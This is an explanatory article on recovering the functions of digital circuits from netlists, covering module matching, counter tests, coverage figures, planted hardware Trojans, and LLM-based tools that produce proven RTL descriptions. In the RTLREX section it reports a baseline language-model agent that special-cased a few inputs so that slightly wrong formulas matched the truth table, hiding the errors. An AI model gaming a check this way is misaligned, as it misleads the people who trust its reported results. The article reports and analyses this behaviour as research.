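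A one-bit match is still weak evidence of a larger module, so the tool looks for matches connected in a pattern that suggests one, such as a chain in which each carry feeds the next. A one-bit selector computes sa + ¬sb, where ¬ means "not", so it outputs a when s is 1 and b when s is 0. Selectors that share the same s probably work together to choose between two words. In the largest of the eight main test designs, a floating-point unit called RISC FPU, the tool found 140 of these wider selectors and 37 adders or subtractors.

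### Following a word through the netlist

*WordRev* (2013), by Wenchao Li, Adrià Gascón, Pramod Subramanyan and others, describes a tool that groups bits into words. Bits that pass through the same adder or selector together probably form a word. Once the tool has a few words, it finds more by tracing where their values go.

The tracing uses symbolic simulation, which runs the gates on symbols as well as on 0 and 1. D stands for a bit of the known word, and X stands for an unknown value. An AND gate with inputs D and 1 outputs D. With inputs X and 0, it outputs 0 whatever the value of X.

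Suppose each bit of a possible new word w comes from two known words, u and v, and a control wire c:

w = ¬(u¬c + vc)

To test whether u reaches w, the tool sets u to D, v to X and c to 0. The term u¬c becomes D, the term vc becomes 0, and w becomes ¬D. If this happens for every bit, w is the inverse of u whenever c is 0. One run covers all values of u because D can be either 0 or 1. The tool repeats the test for all eight settings of every group of three nearby control wires.

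Subramanyan and colleagues report that the technique from *WordRev* worked better than their earlier method of tracing words, which looked for symmetry in the wiring. *WordRev* also lets an analyst specify a sequence of operations on words and extracts the gates that carry it out. The paper demonstrates the tool on a system-on-chip of about 400,000 cells.

### Matching a module under the right settings

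Cuts of six wires are too small for many modules, and some modules have no repeating pattern of one-bit functions. For these, the tool takes two words that lead to a third and cuts out all the logic between them. The resulting subcircuit C has two data words as inputs, and usually some extra wires as well. Subramanyan and colleagues call these side inputs. They may determine which operation C performs, so comparing C with a reference adder only makes sense for a particular setting. The tool therefore poses a question with two quantifiers:

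there is a Y such that, for all X: C(X, Y) = R(X)

The tool connects the outputs of C and the reference module R to a comparator and gives the formula to a solver. The solver searches for a setting Y of the side inputs that makes C and R agree on all data X.

An 8-bit unit that can add or subtract shows how this works. Its side input s inverts every bit of B when it is 1, and also serves as the incoming carry:

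output = A + (B XOR s) + s

If s is 0, the output is A + B for all 65,536 pairs of inputs, so the unit matches a reference adder. If s is 1, inverting B gives 255 − B, and adding A and 1 gives A + 256 − B. The 256 doesn't fit in an 8-bit word, so the output is A − B modulo 256. For example, A = 0 and B = 1 give 255, whereas an adder would give 1. The unit is therefore labeled an adder when s is 0 and a subtractor when s is 1.

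The order of the quantifiers matters. A part that ignores its data and outputs an 8-bit side word Y doesn't add, but it would pass if the solver could choose a new setting for each input, because for every A and B there is a Y that equals A + B. Requiring one setting for all the data excludes this part.

The main demonstration was on oc8051, an open-source version of the 8051 microcontroller. The tool identified the microcontroller's 8-bit arithmetic unit, which adds, subtracts, rotates or negates depending on the side inputs. Matching one-bit functions could not have found this unit, because it has no single function until the side inputs are set.

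This result needed some manual intervention, although Subramanyan and colleagues describe their techniques as needing none. Because arithmetic units vary from chip to chip, they first studied the 8051's instruction set to learn which operations to expect and how wide the inputs were. The solver's answer is still valid, but the result doesn't show that the tool would identify an undocumented arithmetic unit.

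The solver also doesn't check whether the rest of the chip ever produces the setting it finds. A unit that subtracts when s is 1 would pass as a subtractor even in a chip where s is always 0.

A failed match rules out the label only for the boundary tested, since one stray inverter can keep an adder from matching. Karadağ and colleagues list this work among methods that assume a perfect division of the netlist into modules. That is a little harsh, since the tool generates its own candidates, but a library match does depend on the right boundary.

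### The counter test

Counters are harder to match against a reference because no two need be alike. One may have a reset, another may count only when some distant part of the chip enables it. Subramanyan and colleagues therefore describe what all counters have in common. In a counter that counts upwards, the next value of bit i is

s + ¬r¬e·qᵢ + ¬r·e·(qᵢ XOR q₁q₂…qᵢ₋₁)

Here q₁ is the lowest bit, r resets the counter, e enables counting, and s sets the bits to 1. Under this formula, an enabled bit toggles when all lower bits are 1 and otherwise keeps its value. Because r, e and s can be any functions of other wires, the formula describes a family of functions.

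Each bit of a counter affects itself and every higher bit, but no lower one. To find candidate counters, the tool therefore searches the wiring for sets of flip-flops that can be ordered so that each has a path to itself and every later flip-flop, but to no earlier one.

A three-bit counter, with counting enabled and no reset, goes through these values:

| Now (q₃q₂q₁) | Next | Bits that toggle |
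|---|---|---|
| 000 | 001 | q₁ |
| 001 | 010 | q₁, q₂ |
| 010 | 011 | q₁ |
| 011 | 100 | q₁, q₂, q₃ |
| 100 | 101 | q₁ |
| 101 | 110 | q₁, q₂ |
| 110 | 111 | q₁ |
| 111 | 000 | q₁, q₂, q₃ |

The lowest bit has no bits below it, so it toggles every time. The middle bit toggles when q₁ is 1, and the highest bit toggles when q₁ and q₂ are both 1.

The solver has to check this without knowing r, e or s. It takes the logic that feeds each flip-flop and fixes the values of the counter's own bits. What remains is a function of the other wires, and this must be the same for every bit:

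| Case | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | What must remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bits all 1, this bit 0 | q₁ = 0 | q₁ = 1, q₂ = 0 | q₁ = q₂ = 1, q₃ = 0 | ¬r·e + s |
| Lower bits all 1, this bit 1 | q₁ = 1 | q₁ = q₂ = 1 | q₁ = q₂ = q₃ = 1 | ¬r¬e + s |
| Some lower bit 0, this bit 1 | cannot occur | q₁ = 0, q₂ = 1 | q₁ or q₂ = 0, q₃ = 1 | ¬r + s |

If the third flip-flop has its own reset, the remaining functions differ. The solver then finds values of the other wires for which the functions give different outputs, and the candidate fails.

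This makes "counter" a claim with stated properties, and one counterexample can refute it. The claim specifies the order of the bits and that they share their control conditions, but not what the chip counts or when.

Passing the test is not proof, because the published comparisons omit the case where a bit and some lower bit are both 0. The formula requires the higher bit to stay 0 in that case unless s sets it. A circuit that counted normally except for jumping from 000 to 101 would violate the formula and still pass all three comparisons. Checking this fourth case would close the gap, and full equivalence proofs against one fixed design leave no such gaps.

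The tool defines several other labels by properties, and any part with those properties gets the label, whatever its designer called it. In a memory, each address must select exactly one stored bit for each output, every stored bit must have an address, and no two words may accept new data at the same time. A decoder turns a code into a signal on one of several wires, so each output must be able to become 1, but no two outputs may be 1 at the same time.

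With these tests, the tool found five counters in oc8051. In RISC FPU, it found seven shift registers (chains of flip-flops that pass bits along) and a block of 32 words of 32 bits each. Another test, for circuits that count the 1s in a word, worked on artificial examples, but the researchers found no such circuit in their test designs.

### Matching patterns of behaviour

Subramanyan and colleagues analyse the gates without running the chip. An earlier method, Li, Wasson and Seshia's behavioural pattern mining (2012), starts from simulation. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2017) describes it as combining pattern mining on simulation traces with model checking. A trace records the values of wires at each clock tick. A pattern might be that one wire always becomes 1 a tick after another wire does. An unknown subcircuit that shows the same patterns as a library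 component becomes a candidate for that component's label.

A trace covers only the inputs that somebody simulated, so shared patterns can be a coincidence. Model checking deals with this by testing whether a property holds in every state the circuit can reach. Subramanyan and colleagues regard model checking as complementary to their method, since somebody must first cut the subcircuit out of the netlist. Karadağ and colleagues note that such behavioural signatures can also match wires to a module's inputs and outputs while identifying the module.

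### Which wire is which bit

Before a solver can compare a subcircuit with a reference adder, someone has to identify which wire carries which bit of each input. Eight wires have 40,320 possible orders, and Fyrbiak and colleagues say that searching for the right one takes a lot of computation. A label such as "memory" is true whatever the order, so a tool can find a register or memory without recovering the order of its bits. But an analyst who sees 00000001 in such a register can't tell which power of two from 1 to 128 it represents.

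Gascón and colleagues note in their slides that most earlier techniques leave the order of bits within words unknown. Their method includes this order in the general formula for a functional label, so the solver finds it. Other methods infer the order from properties of the function. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023), a study by Simon Klix and colleagues of a small FPGA in the iPhone 7, describes how to do this for adders. The lowest input bit can affect every bit of the sum through the carries, while the highest usually affects only one. In a three-bit adder without a carry output, the bits of each input word, from lowest to highest, affect three, two and one bits of the sum, which gives their order.

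This clue doesn't show which bits belong to A and which to B. Two input bits with the same place value contribute equally to the sum, so swapping them doesn't change the result. There are 128 ways to divide an 8-bit adder's 16 input wires into two words, and every one gives a correct adder, so testing the adder alone can't distinguish them. The analyst has to look at where the wires come from, or at which pins of the FPGA's dedicated carry gates they connect to.

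Once the order of the bits in one word is known from an adder or a memory, software can carry that order along the data path to registers and selectors. Subramanyan and colleagues did this in some cases. Klix and colleagues automated it, taking candidate orders from the structures on either side of a word and discarding any that were internally inconsistent. They assigned an order to 605 of the 843 groups of pins in the parts of the FPGA that handle data. They had no ground truth for these orders, but the calculations they reconstructed from them reproduced outputs recorded from a real phone.

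### Choosing between overlapping labels

The algorithms in Subramanyan and colleagues' tool work independently, so several may include the same gate in the modules they report. Before any selection, the tool reported 5,447 decoders in oc8051, a design with only 8,164 gates. An earlier version, described in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013), dropped any module that lay wholly inside another and left a person to resolve the remaining conflicts.

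The later tool makes the selection with an integer linear program, a method for choosing whole numbers that maximise a total within given limits. Each module i has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the module stays in the output and 0 if it doesn't:

maximise Σ sizeᵢ·xᵢ

For every gate, the variables of the modules that contain it may add up to at most 1.

The program selects non-overlapping modules that together cover as much of the netlist as possible, measuring a module's size by its number of gates and flip-flops. A second version selects the fewest modules that reach a coverage target, because a shorter list is easier for an analyst to read.

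Suppose a 5-bit selector has four gates for each bit, and the gates for two of the bits also belong to a 200-gate memory. If the program must keep or drop whole modules, it keeps the memory and drops the selector. The tool can also split a selector into its bits, and the program then keeps the memory and the other three bits, 212 gates in total.

On the test designs, allowing such splits raised coverage by 0.5 to 11.8 percentage points. The largest gain was on a design called router, from 52.5% to 64.3%. These gains came from changing which existing labels the tool could report together, not from any new information about the chip.

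Being chosen under either objective is not evidence that a label is true. When two labels claim the same gates, the program can choose the one that covers more gates even if the analyst has better reason to believe the other. Often both are correct, because part of a memory consists of selectors, just as the multiplier c6288 consists of adders, but the program keeps only one. In one experiment, Subramanyan and colleagues show the results both before and after selection because a discarded module might contain the important clue.

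### What coverage measures

The headline result is coverage, the percentage of a design's gates that end up in a labelled module. Subramanyan and colleagues report it for eight designs:

| Design | Type | Gates | Coverage before selection | Coverage after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| router | on-chip router | 896 | 65% | 64% |
| eVoter | voting machine | 1,360 | 53% | 45% |
| Open8 | processor | 1,807 | 70% | 62% |
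| cpu8080 | processor | 2,258 | 64% | 61% |
| ae18 | processor | 3,466 | 69% | 65% |
| MIPS16 | processor | 6,986 | 94% | 93% |
| oc8051 | microcontroller | 8,164 | 79% | 76% |
| RISC FPU | floating-point unit | 14,291 | 78% | 73% |

The three largest designs did best because they contain a lot of repeated logic for handling data. In the smaller ones, a larger share of the gates is irregular control logic, which the tool mostly isn't designed to identify.

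They also analysed a much larger system-on-chip, which they call BigSoC for confidentiality. It has 375,090 combinational elements, which are the gates and similar parts that store nothing. They first removed buffers, delays and pairs of inverters that cancel out, leaving 168,730 elements. The reported coverage is 68% of these, or about 115,000.

This analysis also used outside information. The searches for counters and shift registers didn't finish on the full design, so the researchers used each core's reset signal to divide the design into the seven cores named in its datasheet. Because they knew that one core drove a display, they wrote an algorithm to find the logic that reads the image from memory. That logic has over 12,000 gates, more than 60% of the core, and finding it helped raise the core's coverage to 88%, the highest of the seven.

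Coverage doesn't measure accuracy. The source code was available for five of the eight smaller designs, but the published results don't include an error rate against it. The evidence for the labels is the checks each module passed, which range in strength from a full comparison with a reference to the three cases of the counter test.

Coverage also doesn't measure how much an analyst has learned, which is why Azriel and colleagues objected to counting gates. In RISC FPU, for example, the 497 selected modules average about 21 gates each. Coverage also depends heavily on the tool. Subramanyan and colleagues reported 85% coverage for RISC FPU in 2013, compared with 73% after selection in the later version, although the netlist had the same number of gates both times.

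The choice of denominator can make a similar difference. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* also tested its method for finding arithmetic on six benchmark designs. For 94% of the chains of carry gates, a solver confirmed an operation under at least one setting of the control wires. The confirmed arithmetic made up between 1% and 91% of each design's combinational gates, with an average of 32%. The 94% figure measures how well the method handles carry chains, while the shares of all gates mostly reflect how much arithmetic each design contains.

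Neither kind of figure corresponds to the 76.9% that McDougall and colleagues gave for the attention head L10H7, because theirs is a share of one component's effect. A gate in a half-explained module would count fully towards coverage if the module passed its check. None of these hardware papers makes the comparison with neural networks, but it shows why a percentage is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of.

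### Two planted backdoors

Subramanyan and colleagues added malicious logic (a hardware Trojan) to two of their designs to see whether partial coverage could still be useful. In the voting machine, a secret sequence of seven key presses sends all later votes to one candidate. In oc8051, five XOR instructions in a row force the arithmetic unit's results to zero. The changes added 56 gates to the voting machine and 25 to oc8051.

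On the altered voting machine, the tool found seven selectors instead of five and two registers instead of one. The extra parts were the logic that replaces the voter's choice with the stored one. The tool labeled these parts even though it left more than half of the design's gates unlabeled, the lowest coverage of the eight designs. On the altered oc8051, it found six counters instead of five, and the new one counted the XOR instructions.

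These comparisons are easier than a real search because the researchers knew what they had added and had a clean version for comparison, which an analyst usually won't have. Some of the other counts changed too. The number of memories reported in oc8051, for instance, fell from four to three, so a changed count doesn't by itself identify the Trojan. Subramanyan and colleagues argue that an analyst with only the altered netlist would very likely have found the Trojan in the voting machine, but they didn't test this with analysts.

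They argue that the sixth counter in oc8051 is suspicious whatever event it counts, because its output feeds decoders that can switch off the arithmetic unit's results and permanently zero the processor's calculations.

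## Ruling out rival functions and proving the right one

A library comparison only works if the library contains the right function. If nothing matches, an analyst has to guess the function from how the part behaves, find inputs on which the guess and its rivals disagree, and then prove that the remaining guess is correct for every input. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does all of this. A large language model chooses which analyses to run and writes candidate descriptions in RTL, and separate tools check them. The program starts from either a netlist without flip-flops or a complete truth table. Both identify the inputs, the outputs and their bit order, so most of the work is finding the function.

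### Inputs that tell candidates apart

One of the test problems, ex255, is a truth table with eight input bits and eight output bits, which makes 256 rows. Suppose an analyst guesses that the input is two 4-bit numbers, a and b, and holds b at 4. Tang and colleagues compare the outputs for the 16 values of a with four candidate functions:

| a | 4a | a + 4 | a XOR 4 | a² + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
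| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 29 |
| 6 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| 7 | 28 | 11 | 3 | 53 |
| 8 | 32 | 12 | 12 | 68 |
| 9 | 36 | 13 | 13 | 85 |
| 10 | 40 | 14 | 14 | 104 |
| 11 | 44 | 15 | 15 | 125 |
| 12 | 48 | 16 | 8 | 148 |
| 13 | 52 | 17 | 9 | 173 |
| 14 | 56 | 18 | 10 | 200 |
| 15 | 60 | 19 | 11 | 229 |

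The real outputs match 4a in every row, but some rows rule out more rival functions than others. XOR with 4 flips bit 2 of a, the bit worth 4. If that bit is 0, flipping it adds 4, so a + 4 and a XOR 4 agree on the eight values 0 to 3 and 8 to 11. The functions 4a and a² + 4 differ by (a − 2)², so they agree only at a = 2. An analyst who tested only a = 2 would see 8 and couldn't choose between those two functions. Testing a = 4 separates all four candidates.

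Other rival functions match all 16 rows where b is 4. In those rows, a part that always multiplies a by 4 gives the same outputs as one that multiplies a by b. The remaining rows rule out the constant multiplier, because for each value of b the output rises by b whenever a rises by 1. The table also rules out signed multiplication. If the bits 1111 stood for −1 instead of 15, multiplying by 4 would give −4, which an 8-bit word stores as 252, but the table has 60. RTLREX confirms that the function is unsigned multiplication by checking it against all 256 rows.

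Netlists can have hundreds of input bits, so nobody can list their rows. For these, RTLREX fits a formula with unknown whole-number coefficients:

y = (c₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + …) mod 2ʷ

Here w is the width of the output, and each t is a term such as an input word, its square or the product of two words. Suppose the hidden function is 3 + 2a + ab. Setting both inputs to 0 gives 3, which is c₀. Raising a to 1 and then to 2 gives 5 and 7, and the equal steps indicate a linear term with coefficient 2 and no square. Raising b alone changes nothing. Setting both inputs to 1 gives 6, which is one more than the separate effects add up to, and this indicates the product term. When a part has control bits, RTLREX repeats the fitting for each combination of their values, whereas the two-quantifier match looks for a single setting that makes the part match a library module.

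The researchers built on earlier programs, including one now known as Hybrid-DATE, which Tang, Li and colleagues introduced in *A Hybrid Approach to Reverse Engineering on Combinational Circuits* (2024). Hybrid-DATE infers the form of the expression from the circuit's structure, runs random inputs through the circuit to get a set of equations, and solves these for the coefficients. The first step is the weak point because if the inferred form is wrong, no choice of coefficients can make the expression correct.

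*WolFEx* (Ho, Chung and colleagues, 2023) instead used failed guesses to choose new inputs. One of its techniques, symbolic regression, searches for the simplest formula that fits a sample of inputs and outputs. In the benchmark test17, one output is 1 when a word called out1 is greater than 7. Suppose the sample contains the out1 values 4, 6 and 8, with outputs 0, 0 and 1. The formula "out1 > 6" fits all three, but an equivalence check finds the counterexample 7, for which the netlist outputs 0 and the formula gives 1. WolFEx adds this counterexample to the sample, and the next search finds "out1 > 7".

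Separating inputs can also establish the mapping. For netlists with unlabelled pins, WolFEx has a mode that guesses the lowest bits of each word from the wiring and works upwards. In an adder, 1 + 1 gives 2, or 10 in binary. If the analyst sets the lowest bit of each input word to 1 and every other input bit to 0, the one output wire that turns on must be the second bit of the sum. In this mode, WolFEx recovered every multi-bit output in 17 of 30 benchmark netlists and some of the multi-bit outputs in two more. Another four had no multi-bit outputs.

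Sometimes no input can separate two labels. For example, an adder that keeps only the lowest eight bits of its result produces the same bits whether its inputs are signed or unsigned. WolFEx checks each word of unknown signedness as both signed and unsigned, and leaves the question open if both pass. Settling it then requires evidence from another output that uses the same word.

### The sum that wrapped at 512

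The netlist test27 shows how much can depend on one well-chosen pair of inputs. It has 3,160 gates, and its designers' description contained 18 additions, 5 subtractions and 25 conditions. Hybrid-DATE failed on it and WolFEx ran out of time. RTLREX's automatic fitting also found nothing at first, so the language model built conditional expressions itself, using simulation results and an analysis of which inputs affect which outputs.

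One of its candidates still failed the equivalence check. The model then had the tools test sums of two input words, in13 and in24, around a power of two. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed −512.

A signed 10-bit word explains this. It can hold values from −512 to 511, because its top bit counts as −512 and the other nine add up to at most 511. The sum 512 sets only the top bit, so the rest of the circuit treats it as −512. The candidate had treated the sum as an ordinary positive number, which is correct from 0 to 511, so any test within that range would have supported the wrong description. After the model changed the affected branches to use a signed 10-bit value, the description passed an exact check.

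Both descriptions add the same two words, and an analyst might label either one "adder", but they differ in the finite width of the result. Tang and colleagues therefore include the width and sign of each intermediate value in a candidate function, along with the operation and its inputs.

### Searching for a disagreement

An equivalence check can prove that the netlist and the candidate agree on every input, not just the chosen ones. It joins them into one larger circuit that feeds both the same inputs, XORs each pair of corresponding outputs, and ORs the results into a single wire. This wire is 1 exactly when the two circuits disagree. A solver then searches for an input that makes the wire 1. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent.

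The formula ab + c agrees with the carry of a full adder, ab + bc + ca, on seven of the eight possible inputs and differs only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. A random test has one chance in eight of finding the difference. But if a circuit that takes two 32-bit words is wrong for just one of the 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, a million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding the error. A solver can use the logic of the gates to rule out whole groups of inputs at once instead of trying each one.

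RTLREX uses one solver that works on gates and another that works on whole words, and both have trouble with multiplication. *RevSCA 2.0* (Mahzoon, Grosse and Drechsler, 2022) explains that general-purpose solvers fail on large multipliers. Decision diagrams, which represent a function as a graph of yes-or-no choices, grow too large for memory as the inputs get wider.

The alternative is algebra. Yu, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Arithmetic Circuits by Function Extraction*, worked out a single polynomial from the gates of a circuit and compared it with the intended function. They tested this on arithmetic circuits with inputs of up to 512 bits. The method treats each bit as the number 0 or 1 and replaces each gate with a formula:

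NOT a = 1 − a

a AND b = ab

a OR b = a + b − ab

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

A half adder has a sum bit s = a XOR b and a carry bit c = a AND b. The carry is worth 2, so the number that the half adder outputs is

s + 2c = (a + b − 2ab) + 2ab = a + b

The products cancel, leaving ordinary addition. The same identity proves a full adder correct, since a full adder consists of two half adders and an OR gate. The first half adder gives s₁ + 2c₁ = a + b. The second adds the incoming carry d, so s₂ + 2c₂ = s₁ + d. The carries c₁ and c₂ are never both 1, so the OR gate outputs c₁ + c₂. The whole output is then

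s₂ + 2(c₁ + c₂) = s₁ + d + 2c₁ = a + b + d

A multiplier contains many such adders, and the same cancellation can pass through all of them. Tang and colleagues' tool looks for such identities by testing every combination of input values on pieces of the netlist with at most three inputs each. A separate checker retests the identities, then uses them to simplify the difference between the netlist and the candidate. If the difference reduces to zero, the two are equivalent.

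Circuits that discard their highest bits must also be checked with modular arithmetic. Ho and colleagues give the example of adding two 2-bit numbers and keeping only two bits of the result. The exact polynomial for the output contains four extra terms, such as −4a₁b₁ and 8a₁a₀b₁b₀. All four have coefficients divisible by 4, so they vanish modulo 4, leaving the plain sum. RTLREX likewise requires the difference to be zero modulo 2ᵂ, where W is the width of the output.

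### A proof in pieces

The benchmark test22 is too hard to check in one step. Its netlist has 91,584 gates, 830 input bits and 69 output bits, so there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible inputs. RTLREX describes it as a sum of 13 products, each with two factors.

To connect the two, RTLREX built a third circuit. This intermediate circuit keeps most of the original gates but replaces the final summation with an adder network whose sums and carries are easy to identify. The proof then has two parts:

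1. The original netlist is equivalent to the intermediate circuit. A gate-level solver can show this because the two circuits share most of their structure.
2. The intermediate circuit is equivalent to the sum of 13 products. The algebraic method can show this because the adders are now explicit.

Together these prove that the original netlist computes the sum of products. The intermediate circuit only has to be equivalent to both the netlist and the sum of products, so it doesn't have to resemble anything the designers had in mind.

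RTLREX can also split a proof at a wire or word inside the netlist. Suppose an internal word T appears to always equal the product of a and b. RTLREX first proves this for every input. It then replaces T with a free input t in both the netlist and the candidate, and proves that the remaining logic agrees for every value of t. This second proof is stricter than necessary because some values of t may never occur in the original circuit, so a failure here doesn't disprove the label.

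Tang and colleagues require a proof built from pieces to cover every output bit and, where they split the work by control settings, every combination of those settings. Each step can use only equalities that the program has already proved. Of the 30 netlists, 15 had a direct proof from a gate-level solver, 6 had an algebraic proof and 9 needed a combination of methods.

### Three possible verdicts

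An equivalence check has three possible results. "Equivalent" means the tool found a proof, and "not equivalent" means it found a counterexample. "Unknown" covers everything else, including a solver running out of time. RTLREX also returns "unknown" if two solvers give contradictory results.

The last verdict is common. RTLREX's standard procedure, which allows each gate-level solver 60 seconds, proved the labels of 18 of the 30 netlists. Stopping there would have left the other 12 with probable labels but no proof. Those 12 needed further algebraic or combined proofs, which had their own limits.

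Ho and colleagues state that WolFEx's equivalence check returns "true" if it finds no counterexample in the time allowed. Tang and colleagues object that this doesn't establish equivalence, since a timeout may only mean that the problem is hard. The objection matters most for netlists with many multiplications, which are the hardest to check and make up a large part of the benchmark. Readers therefore can't assume that all 26 of WolFEx's reported solutions were proved correct, though the objection doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Some of WolFEx's expressions don't depend on the check, because full polynomial rewriting derives them directly from the gates.

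The evidence for descriptions from *GenEDA* (Fang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) is weaker still. The system connects a neural network that reads netlists to a language model that writes text and code. In one task, it writes RTL for nine arithmetic designs from the dataset of the gate classifier GNN-RE. The researchers run the RTL on a testbench, a set of prepared inputs, and have a GPT model score it. As Tang and colleagues point out, a testbench can't guarantee anything about the inputs it leaves out.

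GenEDA also describes circuits in English, which is closer to what most people mean by a functional label. Fang and colleagues compare each description with a reference text that GPT-4o wrote from the original RTL and experts checked. Their measures include word and phrase overlap and a similarity score from GPT-4o. Word overlap is a poor test of function because "the output is 1 when a is greater than b" and "the output is 1 when a is less than b" differ by one word but describe opposite comparisons.

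In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) are more careful about unfinished checks. Their system, LOCA, recovers RTL from netlists that include flip-flops, so it must prove that the outputs match at every clock tick after a reset, for any sequence of inputs. They rechecked 152 of their successful results with a second set of tools, which confirmed 147, found no errors, and ran out of time on the other five. The paper reports those five separately.

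Even a completed proof depends on assumptions about what each gate does. Efe and colleagues tested this by giving each type of gate in a small netlist a false name, so that an AND gate might appear as an OR. Random simulation, combined with knowledge of how the defender had synthesised the circuit, still left 379 possible assignments of functions to the names. LOCA can prove that a description matches the netlist under any one of these assignments, but the proof doesn't show that the assignment is correct.

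### Exact but unnamed

RTLREX produced a proven description for all 30 netlists, compared with 23 solutions reported for Hybrid-DATE and 26 for WolFEx. The netlists average 6,913 gates, and the descriptions average 16.6 operators and similar constructs. All 30 descriptions met the researchers' standard for "high-level", meaning they express the computation in terms of words, or fields within a word, instead of single bits.

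The second problem set was 100 truth tables with 8 to 16 input bits. These tables are small enough to check in full, so the researchers compared every output in every row, about 4.5 million rows in all. They also ran a baseline agent with the same language model, general-purpose software, checker and ten-minute limit, but without RTLREX's specialised tools for recognising functions.

| Result | RTLREX | Baseline agent |
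|---|---|---|
| Exact and high-level | 80 | 74 |
| Exact, but only as single-bit logic | 20 | 4 |
| Exact, but with patches for particular inputs | 0 | 3 |
| Disproved by a counterexample | 0 | 1 |
| Check ran out of time | 0 | 1 |
| No description produced | 0 | 17 |

RTLREX matched all 100 tables exactly but gave only 80 of them a high-level description. The baseline matched 81 and gave 74 a high-level description. Whether a description is exact is a separate finding from whether it gives the function a meaningful name.

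A lookup table is the simplest way to describe a circuit exactly without identifying its function. For ex255, it would store all 256 outputs. It would pass the equivalence check, but a reader would learn nothing from it about multiplication. A copy of the original netlist would also pass. Similarly, the descriptions of the 20 tables that RTLREX described only in single-bit logic are correct, but they leave open whether those tables have a higher-level function that RTLREX missed or none at all.

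The three patched results are more instructive because each of them is nearly a name. All three problems are functions of a 16-bit floating-point number, a format that stores a number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. In each case the baseline wrote a general formula and then overrode it for a few inputs:

| Problem | Inputs overridden | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|
| ex223 | 1 | Returns a stored output |
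| ex227 | 6 (three positive numbers and their negatives) | Returns stored outputs |
| ex228 | 2 (one positive number and its negative) | Lowers the computed exponent and fraction, read as one number, by 1 |

With these patches, the descriptions match every row of the truth table. The researchers didn't count these descriptions as high-level because the exceptions come from the table rather than from any rule of the function. They allowed special rules for infinity, zero and "not a number" because these belong to the number format. RTLREX found descriptions of all three functions that need no patches, which suggests that the baseline's formulas were slightly wrong and the patches hid the errors.

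Without its patch, the formula for ex223 would presumably be right on 65,535 of 65,536 inputs, or 99.998%. Someone who saw only that percentage might accept the label without looking for the exception. None of these papers discusses labels for neurons or attention heads, but the 76.9% for the head L10H7 is also an average and can also hide exceptions.

A proof also doesn't single out one description as the right one. Tang and colleagues note that an algebraic expression, a case statement and several forms of single-bit logic can all represent the same function. In test19, the designers' description used 45 additions, while RTLREX's computes the same function with 5 by sharing intermediate results. Both descriptions are high-level. The proof establishes the function, but the original design may have been organised differently.

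### Who decides what counts as high-level

An equivalence check can't show whether a description is high-level. Tang and colleagues decided this by source review, in which someone read the RTL and judged whether it expressed a computation on words or fields. Their rules excluded copies of the netlist, lookup tables that list the inputs, expanded single-bit logic and patches for particular inputs. For the 30 netlists, the description also had to score at least 70% lower than the original, with one point for each gate and for most operators. These rules make the review easier to repeat, but it still depends on judgement, unlike the proofs.

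Choosing the exact description with the lowest score would not be enough. Under the scoring rules for truth tables, the patched version of ex228 scores 57 points and RTLREX's unpatched version scores 61, so a program that used only this rule would choose the patched version.

Average description length can also mislead. RTLREX's descriptions were 95.7% shorter on average across the 81 tables that both systems matched exactly, but 31.1% shorter across the 74 of these for which both gave a high-level description. The other seven tables account for about 98% of the baseline's total description length, so the larger figure mostly reflects a few very long descriptions.

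Efe and colleagues faced the same problem and chose a measure that needs no reviewer. They count the single-bit operators (AND, OR, XOR and NOT) in the netlist and in the recovered description:

R = 1 − (operators in the description ÷ operators in the netlist)

R is 0 for a copy of the netlist and 1 for a description that replaces all of these operators with operations such as additions and comparisons. A run succeeds only if it produces a proven description with R above 0.6, and runs that return nothing count as failures. By this standard, 88 of 119 runs succeeded, and LOCA succeeded at least once for 17 of the 21 combinations of language model and design.

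Like RTLREX's cost, R can reward the wrong thing. A large table would score well because it uses no single-bit operators. The researchers therefore checked separately that table entries and similar constructs never amounted to more than 9% of the netlist's gates. They also hid R from the language models so that the models couldn't optimize for it.

One of their controls shows why they needed such a measure. Given the whole netlist of a publicly available serial controller, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered compact RTL in four of five attempts. The researchers then changed the controller's behaviour in four places, and all five attempts on the altered netlist produced gate-level copies. The earlier successes may therefore have come from the model's memory of the public design. A proof alone wouldn't have revealed the difference in output, since a faithful gate-level copy also passes.

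Efe and colleagues also tested whether a higher R makes a description easier to understand. They took 42 proven versions of one small design, ranging from the raw netlist to the designers' own RTL, and removed the names. They then asked Claude Haiku 5.5 a set of 19 questions about the circuit's behaviour and checked its answers by simulation. It answered 44% correctly for versions with R below 20%, 82% to 87% for versions with R of 40% or more, and 79% for the designers' RTL. The test covered only one model and one design, but since none of the versions had meaningful names, the improvement must have come from how the descriptions expressed the computation.

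## Naming the purpose of a whole chip or board

A proof that a group of gates multiplies two words doesn't explain what the device uses the product for. The same multiplier could scale a sound, rotate an image or control a motor. No library of modules lists the purpose of a whole chip, because the purpose also depends on the order of the operations, the constants they use and what the chip connects to.

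*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* describes the whole process of working out one chip's purpose from its netlist. The chip is the small FPGA in the iPhone 7, which Apple calls Maggie in its firmware.

### What the analysts knew at the start

When the phone came out in September 2016, people began to guess what the chip was for. A Forbes headline that October suggested it could be key to Apple's "AI push". The chip's part number didn't reveal its purpose, because it identifies an FPGA from Lattice's iCE40 family, whose function depends on the configuration file it loads. Chips from the same family are also in a Samsung phone, a Pebble watch and Apple's Vision Pro headset.

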